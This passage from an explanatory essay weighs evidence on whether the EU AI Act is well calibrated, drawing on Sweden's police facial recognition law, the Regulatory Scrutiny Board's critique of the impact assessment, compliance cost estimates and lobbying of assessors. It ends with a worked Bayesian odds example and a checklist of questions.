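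It is hard to say how far the Act caused this. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that gang shootings in Sweden had killed 23 bystanders in three years, so the government had its own reasons. Without the Act, it could probably have passed a broader law. Hungary went further and passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events. Legal experts say the AI Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Yet the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* records that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the Act's bans began to apply. Although EDRi's complaint was wrong about the text, it correctly predicted what some governments would do with it.

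Complaints about actual police searches may be scarce because the people who could complain most precisely may not know that the police searched for them. Under Sweden's law on real-time facial recognition by police, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), secrecy can delay the notice to a person the police searched for. If secrecy still applies after 18 months, the police never have to send it.

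### Evidence from assessors

Before the Commission proposes a major law, its officials usually write an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), a body within the Commission, then checks the assessment. In December 2020 it gave the assessment for the AI Act a negative opinion. The officials had not presented a complete set of options, justified their choice of four banned practices or properly explained the list of high-risk systems. They also hadn't shown whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board told them to make clear "what success would look like" as well. It approved a revised version in March 2021, but complained that the cost figures still lacked sources.

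The Board's criticisms are far more useful than "too strict" or "too weak" because each one identifies something officials could fix. However, the Board judges the analysis rather than the law, and an excellent assessment can support a bad rule. The officials who write the assessment usually want the proposal to go ahead, and a negative opinion doesn't necessarily stop them. The Board rejected a second version of the assessment for another proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but later let the department proceed.

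The assessment for the AI Act also covered only half of the question. Nobody can tell whether a rule is calibrated from its costs alone, but the officials described the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". They did estimate costs to businesses:

| Cost of a high-risk system | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | €6,000–7,000 per application |
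| Meeting the requirements, recurring | €5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
| Auditing the company's quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day |

Officials estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements for the first time and verifying compliance would cost between €9,000 and €14,500 for one application. A ten-day audit would add €10,000 to €20,000, so the total depends heavily on how long an audit takes, and the officials said only that this varied with complexity. The Board asked them to explain why their figures differed from those in the study they relied on. In 2026 lawmakers acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, but they blamed late standards and slow national authorities, which the officials could hardly have included in their estimate. Such disputes are hard to settle because the companies hold the invoices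 and gain from high estimates, while officials who want a law passed gain from low ones.

The 2026 amendment passed without a full impact assessment. The Commission published a staff working document with its proposal, and EDRi (2026) objected that officials had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and held no proper public-interest consultation. If EDRi is right, the evidence for loosening the Act came largely from companies that wanted it loosened. Nobody can use official impact assessments to compare the 2024 and 2026 versions, because the assessment for the 2024 version covered a draft without duties for general-purpose models, and the 2026 version had no full assessment.

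Evaluations after a law takes effect can use actual costs and harm instead of forecasts. But they arrive late, and they often come from the institution that proposed the law, as the Commission's reports on the GDPR did. Lawmakers amended the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied, so there was nothing to evaluate. An evaluator also needs to know what the law was supposed to achieve and to have figures from before it began, which is why the Board's request for a definition of success mattered.

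Expert panels are quicker. *Red Tape, Neatly Folded* (Vallianos, 2026) reports a panel's ratings of an EU package simplifying environmental law. On a scale from 0 (complete regulation) to 10 (complete deregulation), with 5 for no change, the average was 6.75. The organisers also had each expert rate 40 imaginary policies, so that they could correct for differences in how people use the scale, and they gave more weight to confident experts. But the panel belongs to a network of free-market think tanks, which labelled the ends of the scale "anti-liberal" and "pro-liberal". If the network chose like-minded experts, these corrections would not remove the bias. The score also shows only which way the experts thought the package moved the law, not whether the law was too strict beforehand.

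Public authorities have interests too. When the EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection bodies, gave their opinion on the AI amendment, they asked for an advisory role in the EU-level sandbox and observer status on the board that coordinates the Act's enforcement. That doesn't make their legal analysis wrong, but a reader should give less weight to their requests for power than to changes they accept against their own interests.

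Companies, campaigners and governments all have reason to lobby assessors if lawmakers trust them. They can supply the data, pay for the study or influence the questions. They can also lobby the officials who interpret a law. *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 23 member states backed a letter in January 2026 asking the Commission not to let its AI Act guidelines undermine law enforcement. An assessment is more useful when the assessors publish their data and say who paid them, because opponents can then look for mistakes.

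### Combining an evaluation with complaints

In the earlier example, a rule had a 20% chance of being calibrated, and complaints from both sides raised that to 29%. Suppose independent evaluators also examine the rule, and they pass 80% of calibrated rules and 20% of badly set ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a pass alone raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. A pass and complaints from both sides together raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.6 × 4 = 1.6, a probability of about 62%.

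| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the rule is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| Complaints from both sides | 0.4 | 29% |
| Evaluators pass the rule | 1 | 50% |
| Complaints from both sides, and evaluators pass the rule | 1.6 | 62% |
| Complaints from both sides, and evaluators fail the rule | 0.1 | 9% |
| Complaints from both sides, and lobbied evaluators pass the rule | 0.64 | 39% |

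In the last row, lobbying has led the evaluators to approve half of all badly set rules. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so their approval is no stronger evidence than complaints from both sides.

The 62% also assumes that evaluators spot every kind of badly set rule equally well. They would probably notice a rule at 5 on the scale more easily than one at 50, but the rule at 5 wouldn't draw complaints from both sides. If they miss more than 20% of the badly set rules that do draw such complaints, the true figure is below 62%. A second evaluation that agreed with the first would raise the 62% to about 87% if the two teams worked separately and were equally accurate, but it would add much less if both used cost figures from the same companies.

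### Questions to ask when both sides object

1. Which article does each side object to, and is it the same one?
2. Which of their factual claims can someone check, and has anyone done so?
3. What has either side conceded against its own interest?
4. Who disagrees within each camp, and about what?
5. What wording does each side propose, and could lawmakers adopt both proposals?
6. Have the complainants signed, left or sued, as their words would suggest?
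7. Who bears costs or harm under the rule but has not complained?
8. What did independent evaluators find, who paid them, and where did their data come from?
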